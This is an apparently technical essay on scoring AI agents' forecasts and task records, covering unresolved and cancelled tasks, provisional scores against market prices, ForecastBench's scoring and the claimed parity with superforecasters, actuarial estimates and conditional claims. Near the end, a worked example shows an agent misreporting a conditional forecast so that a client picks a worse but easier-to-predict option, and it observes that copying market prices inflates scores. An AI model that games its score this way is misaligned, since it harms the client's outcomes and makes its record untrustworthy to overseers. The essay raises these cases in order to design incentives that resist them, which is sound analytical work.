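The same paper describes a study of 48 transplant patients in which the conclusion about whether a cure model was suitable reversed when the researchers ignored data from after the first year. The trial had actively followed patients for only that year, and the researchers suspected that reporting had changed afterwards. The same thing could easily happen in a track record if people check new tasks every week and never look at old ones. The curve will then flatten because later outcomes go unrecorded, which is another reason to record when someone last checked each task.

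Yuen and Musta argue that, when in doubt, it is safer to assume that follow-up is too short unless there is strong evidence that it is long enough. Waiting longer than necessary wastes time, but stopping too early gives a wrong value for c, which in a track record means writing off tasks that would have resolved.

### Three success rates when some tasks are cancelled

Cancelled tasks need their own category because they can no longer succeed or fail. Statisticians call such a cancellation a *competing event*. Suppose a company gave an agent 100 tasks, of which 50 succeeded and 20 failed, and cancelled the other 30. How the company should calculate the agent's success rate depends on what it wants to know.

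| Question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| How often does a task given to the agent end in success? | 50/100 = 50% |
| How often does a task that gets a verdict succeed? | 50/70 = 71% |
| How often would tasks succeed if the company never cancelled any? | between 50/100 = 50% and 80/100 = 80% |

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk of an event "without elimination" of competing events from the risk "under elimination". The 50% is the first kind, and the company can calculate it directly. The range from 50% to 80% is for the second kind, which is what would happen if no task were cancelled, and nobody has observed that. The 71% is neither, though it would equal the second if the cancelled tasks would have succeeded as often as the others. The company can't check that from the counts.

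Suppose a second agent had 50 successes, 45 failures and five cancellations. Both agents succeeded on 50% of the tasks they started, but the second agent's success rate among judged tasks is only 53%. It may be the worse agent, or its manager may have let failing projects continue instead of cancelling them. If 25 of the first agent's 30 cancelled tasks would have failed, the two records differ only because those tasks were cancelled before they could fail.

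Young and colleagues distinguish a treatment's total effect, which includes its effect through competing events, from its direct effect, which excludes it. A company choosing an agent usually cares about the total effect, because cancelled projects cost money whatever the reason. A developer that wants to know whether a new version writes better plans cares about the direct effect. In either case, the share of cancelled tasks should be reported with the success rate, because cancellations can hide failures.

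Recording why tasks were cancelled can narrow the range. If 20 of the 30 cancelled tasks ended because of a budget cut unrelated to their progress, the company can leave those out and treat only the other ten as unknown. The success rate if nothing had been cancelled is then between 50/80 and 60/80, or 62.5% to 75%. But it isn't always clear what success would have meant for a cancelled task, such as the launch of a product that a company dropped because its market had collapsed.

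### Annulled questions

Forecasting platforms have explicit rules for closing a question without a verdict. Metaculus has used two labels since April 2023. A question resolves as *ambiguous* if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. It is *annulled* if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, typically because its author overlooked a possible outcome or relied on an assumption that proved false. Neither kind is scored. Metaculus tries to save questions when it can. For example, if a data source disappears, administrators look for an equivalent one unless the question's wording rules this out.

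Leaving annulled questions out biases the score unless yes and no are equally likely to end in annulment. Suppose a question asks whether a company is secretly developing a product. A leak could prove a yes, but nothing could prove a no, so the question will end as a yes or be annulled. An agent that correctly says 30% is scored only when the answer is yes, with a Brier score of 0.49 each time. This is the same as the early-resolution bias, except that waiting doesn't remove it. Metaculus lists this imbalance among its reasons for annulling a question.

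AI systems now write and resolve forecasting questions too. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* produced 1,499 questions, and an expert checked 100 of them by hand. Three needed to be annulled because data was missing, which gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary figures.

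The paper compares this favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. However, the interval includes 8%, and the system's questions all resolved within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus run for years. Metaculus points out that good questions get harder to write the further ahead they resolve.

The automatic resolver annulled questions much less often than the expert. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, and gave a yes or no to two of the three that the expert annulled. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used only when the other agents disagreed. The three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none. If 3.9% of all the questions needed annulment, or about 58, then around fifty probably received a yes or no they shouldn't have. A low annulment rate can therefore mean either that the questions were good or that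 the resolver guessed.

### Writing off old tasks

Someone who keeps a long record will eventually want to close tasks that have been open too long. The usual options are to close them as failures, void them, or leave them open.

Suppose that of 100 tasks, 42 will succeed after an average of one month, 28 will fail after an average of six months, and 30 will never resolve. Waiting times are exponential within each of the first two groups. The true success rate is 42% of all started tasks, or 60% of those that will ever resolve. The table shows the score once every task has either resolved or passed the age limit.

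| Treatment of tasks without an outcome | Limit of 3 months | Limit of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Close as failure | 40% | 42% |
| Close as void | 78% | 63% |
| Leave open, and eventually score all resolved tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Record as "no outcome by this age" | 40% succeeded, 11% failed, 49% no outcome | 42% succeeded, 24% failed, 34% no outcome |

Closing tasks as failures gives the same number as a fixed-window score. That score is close to the 42% here because successes are quick. If successes took six months and failures one, the score with a three-month limit would be 17%. A larger problem is that closing tasks this way puts false verdicts in the record. With a 12-month limit, the record shows 58 failures, although only 28 tasks will ever fail. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of the same mistake in labelling texts, where coding every unclear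 case as zero can make labels more consistent but less valid. It recommends marking a case as unclear whenever another label is defensible. The best-case and worst-case bounds widen as more cases are marked unclear, and they can be too narrow if too few are.

Closing tasks as void makes the bias in the resolved-only score permanent. That score usually becomes more accurate as slow failures are recorded, but with a three-month limit most of them never are, so the score stays at 78% however long the company waits.

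Leaving tasks open avoids both errors, but the dead ones accumulate. If the agent starts 100 such tasks a month, about 930 will be open after two years, and 720 of those will be dead. The best-case and worst-case bounds will be 39 points apart, and the gap will never fall below 30 points because the dead tasks can't resolve.

Recording "no outcome by this age" preserves the most information. The company stops checking the task but makes no claim about how it would have ended, and all estimates up to the age limit remain valid. If a result turns up later, the company can add it. But it shouldn't use late results to estimate success beyond the limit unless it searches equally hard for them in every task.

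The age limit must also be the same for every task, since closing only those that look hopeless would remove mostly failures. It must be the same for every agent being compared, too. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* also reports that Devin automatically withdraws inactive pull requests, which is in effect a write-off rule with a very short age limit that applies only to Devin.

To choose the limit, a company can calculate the probability that an open task will never resolve, which is the never-resolving share divided by the share still open. In the example, this is 61% at three months (30/49) and 89% at 12 months. Silva-Resende and colleagues describe a rule from cancer research that treats patients as cured once the equivalent probability reaches 95%. In the example, tasks would reach that threshold at about 17 months. The rule requires an estimate of c, so a company with a short track record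 can't use it yet.

Checking a random sample of old open tasks can provide some of the missing information sooner, because some may already have outcomes that nobody recorded. The expert who checked the automatically written questions needed an average of 13 minutes for each, even with help from AI. At that rate, checking 50 old forecasts would take about 11 hours and give a rough idea of how many already have an answer.

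## Provisional scores while the outcome is awaited

A company that has to choose between two agents this month can't wait until next March to find out the price of copper. It can give each pending task a *provisional score* based on a stand-in for the outcome, then replace that score once it knows the outcome. The stand-in can be a milestone, a prediction from several early signs, the consistency of the agent's own forecasts, or a current market price. Any of these can rank two agents wrongly, so each must meet a condition.

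### Milestones

The company may care whether a code change is still in place after a year, but until then it only knows whether the change was merged. Suppose agent A gets 80 of 100 changes merged and agent B gets 60 of 100. If 70% of merged changes last a year for both agents, A will have 56 lasting changes and B will have 42, so ranking the agents by merges gives the right order. But if 50% of A's merged changes last and 80% of B's do, the totals are 40 and 48, and ranking by merges puts the worse agent first.

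Merging predicts success in both cases, since a change that nobody merges can't last at all. A good milestone needs more than that. The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition for medical trials in 1989. Applied to agents, it is

P(success | milestone, agent) = P(success | milestone).

Once the company knows whether a task passed the milestone, knowing which agent did it should not help predict how the task will end. Some milestones used in medicine have failed this test. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. When researchers compared some of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more of the patients taking the drugs died.

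Merges probably fail the test too. Rahman and colleagues found that later commits modified a larger share of Devin's merged lines than of those from Copilot, Codex and similar agents. The projects also differed, so the agents may not explain the whole gap. A company can run its own comparison by checking whether different agents' old tasks ended equally well after passing the same milestone.

### Predicting the outcome from several early signs

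A record usually contains several early signs, not only a single milestone. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, combines such signs into one prediction. With this method, the company would take old tasks whose outcomes it knows, calculate how often tasks with each combination of early signs succeeded, and apply those rates to the new agent's tasks.

| Status after 30 days | Old tasks still in place after a year | New agent's tasks | Expected to last |
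|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, not edited since | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Merged, then edited | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Not merged | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 53 |

The new agent's provisional success rate is 53%. Prentice's condition now applies to all the signs together, which makes it easier to meet. For example, sloppy code may get merged as often as careful code, but people will probably edit the sloppy code sooner. The early signs must also have the same relationship to the final outcome for new tasks as they did for old ones. If the company has since stopped reviewing changes before it merges them, its old survival rates are probably too high.

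Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. Using employment in the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. This is a favourable case because early and later employment are the same kind of thing. An agent's early signs, such as a quick merge or a polite review, can be quite unlike the final outcome.

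### Consistency between an agent's own forecasts

Many forecasts have no useful milestones, but the company can check immediately whether an agent's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that copper will cost more next March and, when someone asks separately, a 60% chance that it won't. Whatever happens, one forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + e, the contradiction makes the average score worse by e²/4, whatever the outcome.

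The penalty for inconsistency is small compared with how wrong a forecast can be, and an agent that always answers 50% avoids it entirely. Consistency is therefore a useful stand-in for accuracy only if consistent agents also tend to be accurate.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten kinds of check on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the size of each model's contradictions with its Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and on questions written from news articles. The best check tested whether the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Contradictions of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the simple yes-and-no check used for copper above,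 the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate.

All the checks combined correlated with the Brier scores at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and how the researchers measured contradictions. Part of this correlation is due to general ability, since better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55.

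Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by adjusting its forecasts until they agreed with each other. This reduced the contradictions they targeted, but it didn't reliably reduce other contradictions or improve accuracy. A company can use consistency checks to find forecasts that need another look, at any time horizon. The researchers published 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve in 2028. But a difference in consistency between two agents is weak evidence about which one forecasts better.

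### Scoring a forecast against a market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly a probability. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a similar number. A company can score its agent against either number while the question is open.

Let m be the true probability of a yes given everything that anyone knows today, and let p be the agent's forecast. The outcome will be 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, so the expected final Brier score is

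m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p² = (p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The agent's error is (p − m)². The rest, m(1 − m), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove today, and it is the same for every agent. If m = 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and a forecast of 0.7 has one of 0.21. The company can therefore rank agents on the same question by (p − m)² before the outcome is known.

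If the record also includes resolved forecasts, the company has to add m(1 − m) to the open ones. One year into the ten-year forecasts about a thousand suppliers, the correct answer of 10% scores 0.81 on each of the ten or so that have gone bankrupt. For a supplier that has survived the first year, the chance of failing in the other nine is about 9.05%, so the same forecast has an expected score of

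(0.1 − 0.0905)² + 0.0905 × 0.9095 = 0.082.

The average over all thousand suppliers is 0.09, which is also the expected score after ten years. So if the current probabilities are right, provisional scores remove the early-resolution bias without discarding anything. Using only (p − m)² for the open forecasts would give an average of 0.009, which is far too good.

### When the price is wrong

Now suppose that the market price is m but the true probability is μ. The provisional gap between forecasts p and q is (p − m)² − (q − m)², when it should be (p − μ)² − (q − μ)². Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap is wrong by

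2(p − q)(μ − m).

Suppose the price m is 0.7 and the true probability μ is 0.85. A forecast of 0.9 looks worse than a forecast of 0.7 by 0.04 when scored against the price, but it is better by 0.02 when scored against the true probability. The error in the score difference is 2 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06. The price ranks the two forecasts correctly as long as m and μ are on the same side of the midpoint between them, which is 0.8 here. A rough price is good enough to compare 0.9 with 0.2, but not to compare two forecasters who are both close to the true probability.

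Over many questions, these errors cancel out if the error in the market price is unrelated to the differences between the agents' forecasts. But an agent with information the price doesn't reflect will tend to depart from the price in the right direction, so the errors don't cancel and its provisional score is worse because it is right. An agent that copies the price always scores (m − m)² = 0, the best possible score. An agent that knows the true probability μ scores (μ − m)², so it looks worse than the copier by exactly the amount by which its expected score on the actual outcome is better.

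This happened on a small scale, or may have, in an experiment at Metaculus. To avoid waiting for outcomes, christian and Wilson (2025), in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, scored bots on open questions as if the crowd's probability c were true:

expected score = 100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

This is the logarithmic counterpart of the expected Brier score, except that higher is better and a forecast of 50% scores 0. Copying the crowd gave the highest possible average on the 230 test questions, 38.8. The researchers used the score to search for better prompts. The best prompt for GPT-4.1 scored 21.5, against 15.0 for the standard prompt, although the error margins overlapped. They acknowledged that the score penalises a bot for being more accurate than the crowd.

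Metaculus then entered both prompts in a tournament with real outcomes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus' research, the new prompt did worse in autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71 for the standard one over about 350 questions. Both differences may be due to chance, since the summary gives no significance test for the tournament result. It suggests several possible causes, including outdated crowd forecasts and differences between the questions.

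Collecting an agent's forecast before it sees the crowd's can prevent copying, and Metaculus does this in its bot tournaments. A company can do the same by recording its agent's forecast before the agent sees any price, but for public markets it has to control what the agent can look up. Even then, an agent that is better than the crowd will still lose points for disagreeing with it.

### How ForecastBench scored open questions

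ForecastBench is a public leaderboard for AI forecasters. Every two weeks its organisers release new questions whose answers are not yet known. *Market questions* come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *Dataset questions* ask about published statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question has up to eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years ahead.

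*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally scored each open market question by the squared distance between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced this with the ordinary Brier score once the question resolved. The paper argued that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. The rule also let *ForecastBench* score every market question from the start.

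The squared distance leaves out m(1 − m), so scores tended to get worse when questions resolved. If the crowd stayed at 70%, a system that answered 70% would score 0 while the question was open and 0.21 on average afterwards. This affects all systems equally if they answer the same questions, but it would favour a newcomer whose questions were mostly open.

When a system left a market question blank, the organisers filled in the crowd forecast, which could earn a nearly perfect provisional score. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some people might find this too generous, but they didn't want systems to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the market sites, and the top models left no blanks anyway.

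A conference presentation in April 2025 by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), also titled *ForecastBench*, still described scoring open questions against the crowd forecast until they resolved. The current leaderboard no longer seems to count open questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market score of the *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They had answered 90 market questions in July 2024, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 alone give a score of 75.58 on the leaderboard's scale, which matches the published score of 75.6 after rounding.

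The market price still matters, but as a measure of difficulty. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced a *difficulty-adjusted* Brier score, which allows comparisons between systems that answered different questions. For a market question with outcome y, it is

(p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where m is the price on the day the forecasts were due. If the true probability was μ, the expected value is (p − μ)² − (m − μ)². A system that copies this price scores exactly 0, and a system that is better than the market scores below 0 on average. This is an improvement on the original rule, under which nobody could beat a copier, but it requires waiting for the outcomes.

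Subtracting the market's score doesn't by itself remove early-resolution bias. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, the market says 10%, and an agent says 20%. If the event happens in the first year, the agent's adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, so it appears to have beaten the market. Averaged over all such questions, the agent's score would be 0.01 worse than the market's.

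### The 50-day wait and the preliminary board

New systems do not appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after they first take part, because Bastani and colleagues found that it takes about that long to estimate performance reliably. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October.

According to Dominus's summary of the analysis behind this rule, agreement between market-question rankings levelled off after 50 days at around 0.8 to 0.9 (apparently a correlation), and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stayed there. A ranking this stable is good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to settle which of two strong systems is better.

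The wait is also too short to test long-range skill. After 50 days, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts from a system's first round have come due. The other six horizons extend to ten years.

A preliminary leaderboard gives results sooner, using only dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the leaderboard, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that a system appears there once at least 225 of these questions have resolved. This typically takes about ten days, so the first scores come from seven-day forecasts. These scores don't favour questions that resolve yes early, because each forecast has a fixed date, but they cover only the shortest horizon.

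The preliminary results have been less stable than headlines suggested. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on this board. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that three of them had dropped below the superforecasters by 13 April, as more questions resolved. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, calls the earlier result noise in a small sample.

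The Forecasting Research Institute considers the preliminary rankings robust, though not final. A system can fall from just above the superforecasters to just below them while its rank among dozens of systems barely changes, so people who announced that AI had overtaken the superforecasters were relying on the least stable part of the result. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. That is harder to dismiss as noise, but the board still covers only dataset questions.

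### The claim of parity with superforecasters

The July announcement stated that several AI systems on the main leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast in August, scoring 76.6 to 75.6.

To test for a difference, the institute calculated how likely a gap at least this large would be if both were equally accurate. The probability was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's. The data therefore don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, since a small or noisy sample can give such values even when accuracy differs.

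The institute listed this among its caveats, saying that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warned that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. Bastani and colleagues had earlier illustrated the problem with GPT-4.5, which had no questions in common with the superforecasters. The two were compared only through other models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

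The same month, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with human forecasts from July 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little. The objection about the date is sound, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. The objection about working alone is partly right. Karger and colleagues report that, halfway through the nine-day exercise, participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts. But an average of only about eight people answered each question, and Good Judgment normally uses at least 16.

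The reply pointed out that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just using market prices. The organisers show entrants on the main leaderboard a price for each market question, usually about ten days old. GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any language model at the time, and Bastani and colleagues had found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

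### What copying the price would score

Dominus calculated what a system would score if it simply submitted the price. The leaderboard now reports the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined as (1 − the square root of the Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. These are the results for market questions in August 2026:

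| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50% until they were given the market price. They then did much better, but worse than if they had just copied the price. So a model with no forecasting skill could get a respectable-looking market score of 68.

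However, copying doesn't explain Cassi's score, because the system scores four points higher than even the newer price. It may still start from the price and improve on it. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market, and with so many tests a few will look good by chance. After correction for this, no entry was significantly better than the market and 442 were significantly worse. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly better. Cassi's average adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Dominus argues that these uncorrected results are still meaningful because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable, although the institute had singled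 out Cassi because of its high score on the same leaderboard.

The test that the 442 lost uses the price on the due date, although Dominus also describes them as losing to the price they were shown. The due-date price is about ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on the 3,175 questions that have both), so probably fewer than 442 lost to the price they were shown. On the published index, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the shown price, and 239 scored no better than copying the newer one.

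A company that scores its own agent can easily calculate the copying score too. If the agent sees a market price, a vendor's quote or last year's answer before forecasting, the company can score that number as if it were another agent's forecast. The company learns more from both scores than from the agent's score alone.

### How insurers estimate claims that nobody has reported yet

A new agent may have too few early results for any of these methods to work well alone. Insurers have a similar problem at the end of every year, because people have not yet reported some claims for accidents that have already happened. One standard solution, the *chain-ladder* method, assumes that total claims from each year's accidents grow over time in the same proportions as those from earlier years.

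Suppose an agent starts 100 tasks a month, and all successes show within three months. The record at the end of March, with each month's tasks treated as starting on the first, might be:

| Tasks started in | Successes after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| February | 30 | 60 | – |
| March | 10 | – | – |

The combined successes for January and February grew from 50 after one month to 100 after two, a factor of 2. January's then grew from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25. The chain-ladder estimate is therefore 60 × 1.25 = 75 successes for February and 10 × 2 × 1.25 = 25 for March.

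March's estimate depends heavily on a few early results. Each success in the first month adds 2.5 to it, so with no successes the estimate would be 0, and with 45 it would be 112.5 out of 100 tasks. (Insurers don't have this last problem, because their claims have no such limit.)

In 1972 the actuaries Bornhuetter and Ferguson proposed using the early results only for what they have already shown, and a prior estimate for the rest:

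estimate = successes so far + (1 − share usually visible by this age) × prior estimate.

If the company expected 60 successes from March's tasks, based on the agent's earlier work, the share visible after one month is 1/2.5 = 40% and the estimate is

10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46.

This is also a weighted average of the other two estimates, with 40% of the weight on the chain-ladder estimate of 25 and 60% on the prior of 60. As the tasks get older, the weight moves from the prior to the agent's actual results. For February, the visible share is 80% and the estimate is 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 72, close to the chain-ladder estimate of 75.

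The drawback of this stability is that an early record mostly reflects what the company already believed. Of the 46 estimated successes for March, 36 come from the prior. If the company uses the previous version's success rate as the prior for a new version, a much worse version will look acceptable for the first month or two. When comparing two new agents, the company should use the same prior for both, or the result will partly reflect the company's earlier expectations.

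Both methods also assume that results keep arriving at the usual pace. If the company hired a second reviewer in March, more of the successes would be recorded in the first month, and the chain-ladder estimate would rise even if the work were no better. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate would rise less, because it counts each early success once instead of multiplying it.

### Recording and revising provisional scores

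The company should label each provisional score with its basis, such as "market price" or "merged after 30 days", and report it separately from final scores. An average of 0.17 might combine 60 resolved forecasts with 140 provisional ones, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell how much of it could still change.

Each provisional score also needs a date and the version of the formula that produced it. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old. Dominus traced this to the conversion to the Brier Index, which adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score before taking the square root. That average rose by 36.9%, while the superforecasters' adjusted score hardly changed. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for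 the best AI system, but comparing that 80.3 with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would be a mistake.

Changes to the formula can be even harder to notice. The leaderboard's data file switched from Brier scores to the index on 4 March 2026 but kept the same column names. Lower numbers were better before that date and higher ones after it.

When the outcome arrives, the company should replace the provisional score with the final one in every average, but keep the old value in the record. If the task becomes void, the company should withdraw the task's provisional score. Otherwise, the last price before a market was annulled would permanently count as a result. A never-resolving task that nobody has closed will keep its provisional score indefinitely, so the company should also show how old each provisional score is.

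Corrections to the method should be as open as corrections to the data. Kučinskas and colleagues originally stated that forecasters maximise their expected Brier Index by reporting their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that this is false for a single forecast. If the true probability is 70%, answering 70% gives an expected index of 58, but answering 100% gives 70. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and published an addendum explaining why it doesn't affect the leaderboard's ranking.

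Finally, the company should publish how much its provisional scores changed when the outcomes came in, using groups of tasks whose deadlines have all passed. If the stand-in is a correct probability and the provisional score includes m(1 − m), the changes should average about zero. An average change in one direction means the stand-in is too generous or too harsh. The company should also check each agent separately, because changes for different agents can cancel out. If agent A's final scores are on average 0.03 better than its provisional ones and agent B's are 0.03 worse, the overall average change is zero. But the provisional scores made A look 0.06 worse relative to B than it was.

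## Conditional claims whose condition does not occur

An agent tells a company, "If you migrate the database this year, hosting costs will fall by a fifth," but the company doesn't migrate. The agent's statement is a *conditional claim*, one of the form "if A happens, B will follow", and only a migration could have tested it directly. Most advice contains claims like this, so a company that often ignores its agent's advice will collect many that it can't check.

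### Three ways to count a hundred claims

Suppose a record contains 100 conditional claims. The condition occurred for 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 proved right.

| Treatment of the 80 void claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12/20 = 60% |
| Count them as right | 92/100 = 92% |
| Count them as wrong | 12/100 = 12% |

Counting void claims as right follows a rule from elementary logic, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The resulting score is useless, because an agent whose conditions never occur gets 100%. If void claims count as wrong, the score is the share of all claims for which both A and B happened. Even a perfect agent couldn't score more than 20% here, and its score would rise if the company followed more of its advice.

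Only the 60% measures accuracy, and it covers only the 20 claims whose condition occurred. The other two numbers, 12% and 92%, are the lowest and highest shares of all 100 claims that could have proved right if every condition had occurred.

A conditional claim becomes void only when its condition can no longer occur. The condition "if you migrate the database" has no deadline, so the claim can stay pending indefinitely. If the condition is "if you migrate the database this year", the claim becomes void on 1 January if no migration has happened. The claim also needs a definition of "migrate". Otherwise, if the company moves half its tables and costs don't fall as predicted, the agent's developer can argue that the condition was never met.

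### The called-off bet

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional claim to a bet. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that someone who bets on "B if A" wins if both happen and loses if A happens without B. The bet is called off if A doesn't happen.

The same idea works for probabilities. If an agent says that B has probability p given A, its penalty is

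A × (B − p)²,

where A and B are 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) uses this formula to test whether a set of conditional probabilities is consistent. If the company migrates, the penalty is the ordinary Brier score. Without a migration the formula gives 0, but the company should leave the claim out of the average, since 0 is also the score for a perfect forecast.

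To see why this rewards honesty, let a be the probability of A, and let q be the true probability of B given A. The expected penalty is a times the expected Brier score of an ordinary forecast:

a[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The expected penalty is lowest at p = q for any a above zero, although a wrong answer adds less to it when the condition is rare. This assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect a.

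The forecast to score is the one the agent gave before anyone knew whether A would happen. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that de Finetti's bet sets a price for "B if A" today, and that keeping that price once A has happened requires a further argument. That argument applies only if someone learns A and nothing else. If the company migrates in November, after its hosting provider has doubled its fees, the agent can reasonably give a new forecast, which the company should record as a separate claim.

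Metaculus uses called-off scoring for pairs of questions. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example about whether Alphabet's market value would decline. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and at 44% if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the second forecast. Once both questions resolve, every pair therefore has one forecast that is scored and one that never will be.

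### When the agent's answer decides what happens

A company usually asks for conditional forecasts because it has a decision to make, and an unconditional forecast can defeat itself by influencing that decision. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can lead to social distancing, which then prevents the cases (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). If policymakers always react this way, a simple yes-or-no forecast can't be right. Separate forecasts of cases with and without distancing can both be right, as long as the forecasts affect case numbers only through the decision about distancing.

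But the answer now affects which condition occurs. Suppose a client asks about two options and picks the one with the higher reported chance of success. Option one has a true chance of 60% and option two has 10%. If the agent reports both honestly, the client picks option one, and the agent's expected Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If the agent says 5% for option one instead, the client picks option two. The agent was honest about that one, so its expected score is

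0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09.

The agent gets a much better score, and the client's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%. The lie won't be visible in the record either. The false 5% forecast is always void, and about a tenth of the agent's many 10% forecasts will have come true, so the agent will look well calibrated.

The agent can improve its expected score by lying here because option two is easier to predict. An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for either a 10% or a 90% chance. If option two had a 90% chance of success, honesty would give both the agent and the client the best result. Boeken and colleagues describe the same incentive in an example about roads. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely announce a terrible jam there so that everyone takes the more predictable road.

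Using several forecasters doesn't by itself solve the problem. In 1999 Hanson proposed the *decision market*, a set of prediction markets, one for each option. The decision maker looks at the prices, chooses an option and voids the markets for the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, consider a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of doing so and developer B 80%, but an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. Each expert earns money for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and voids the market on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert raises A's number to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for correcting A's number.

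Othman and Sandholm first analysed the problem in 2010. They showed that if the manager of a decision market always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the forecasters' best strategy. With only one forecaster, a suitable rule can reward naming the best option truthfully.

### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

Chen and colleagues found a way to make honesty the best strategy, but it has a price. The company has to choose every option with some probability above zero, and divide the score by the probability of the option it chose. If d₁ and d₂ are these probabilities and s₁ and s₂ are the expected Brier scores for the two options, the agent expects

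d₁ × s₁/d₁ + d₂ × s₂/d₂ = s₁ + s₂.

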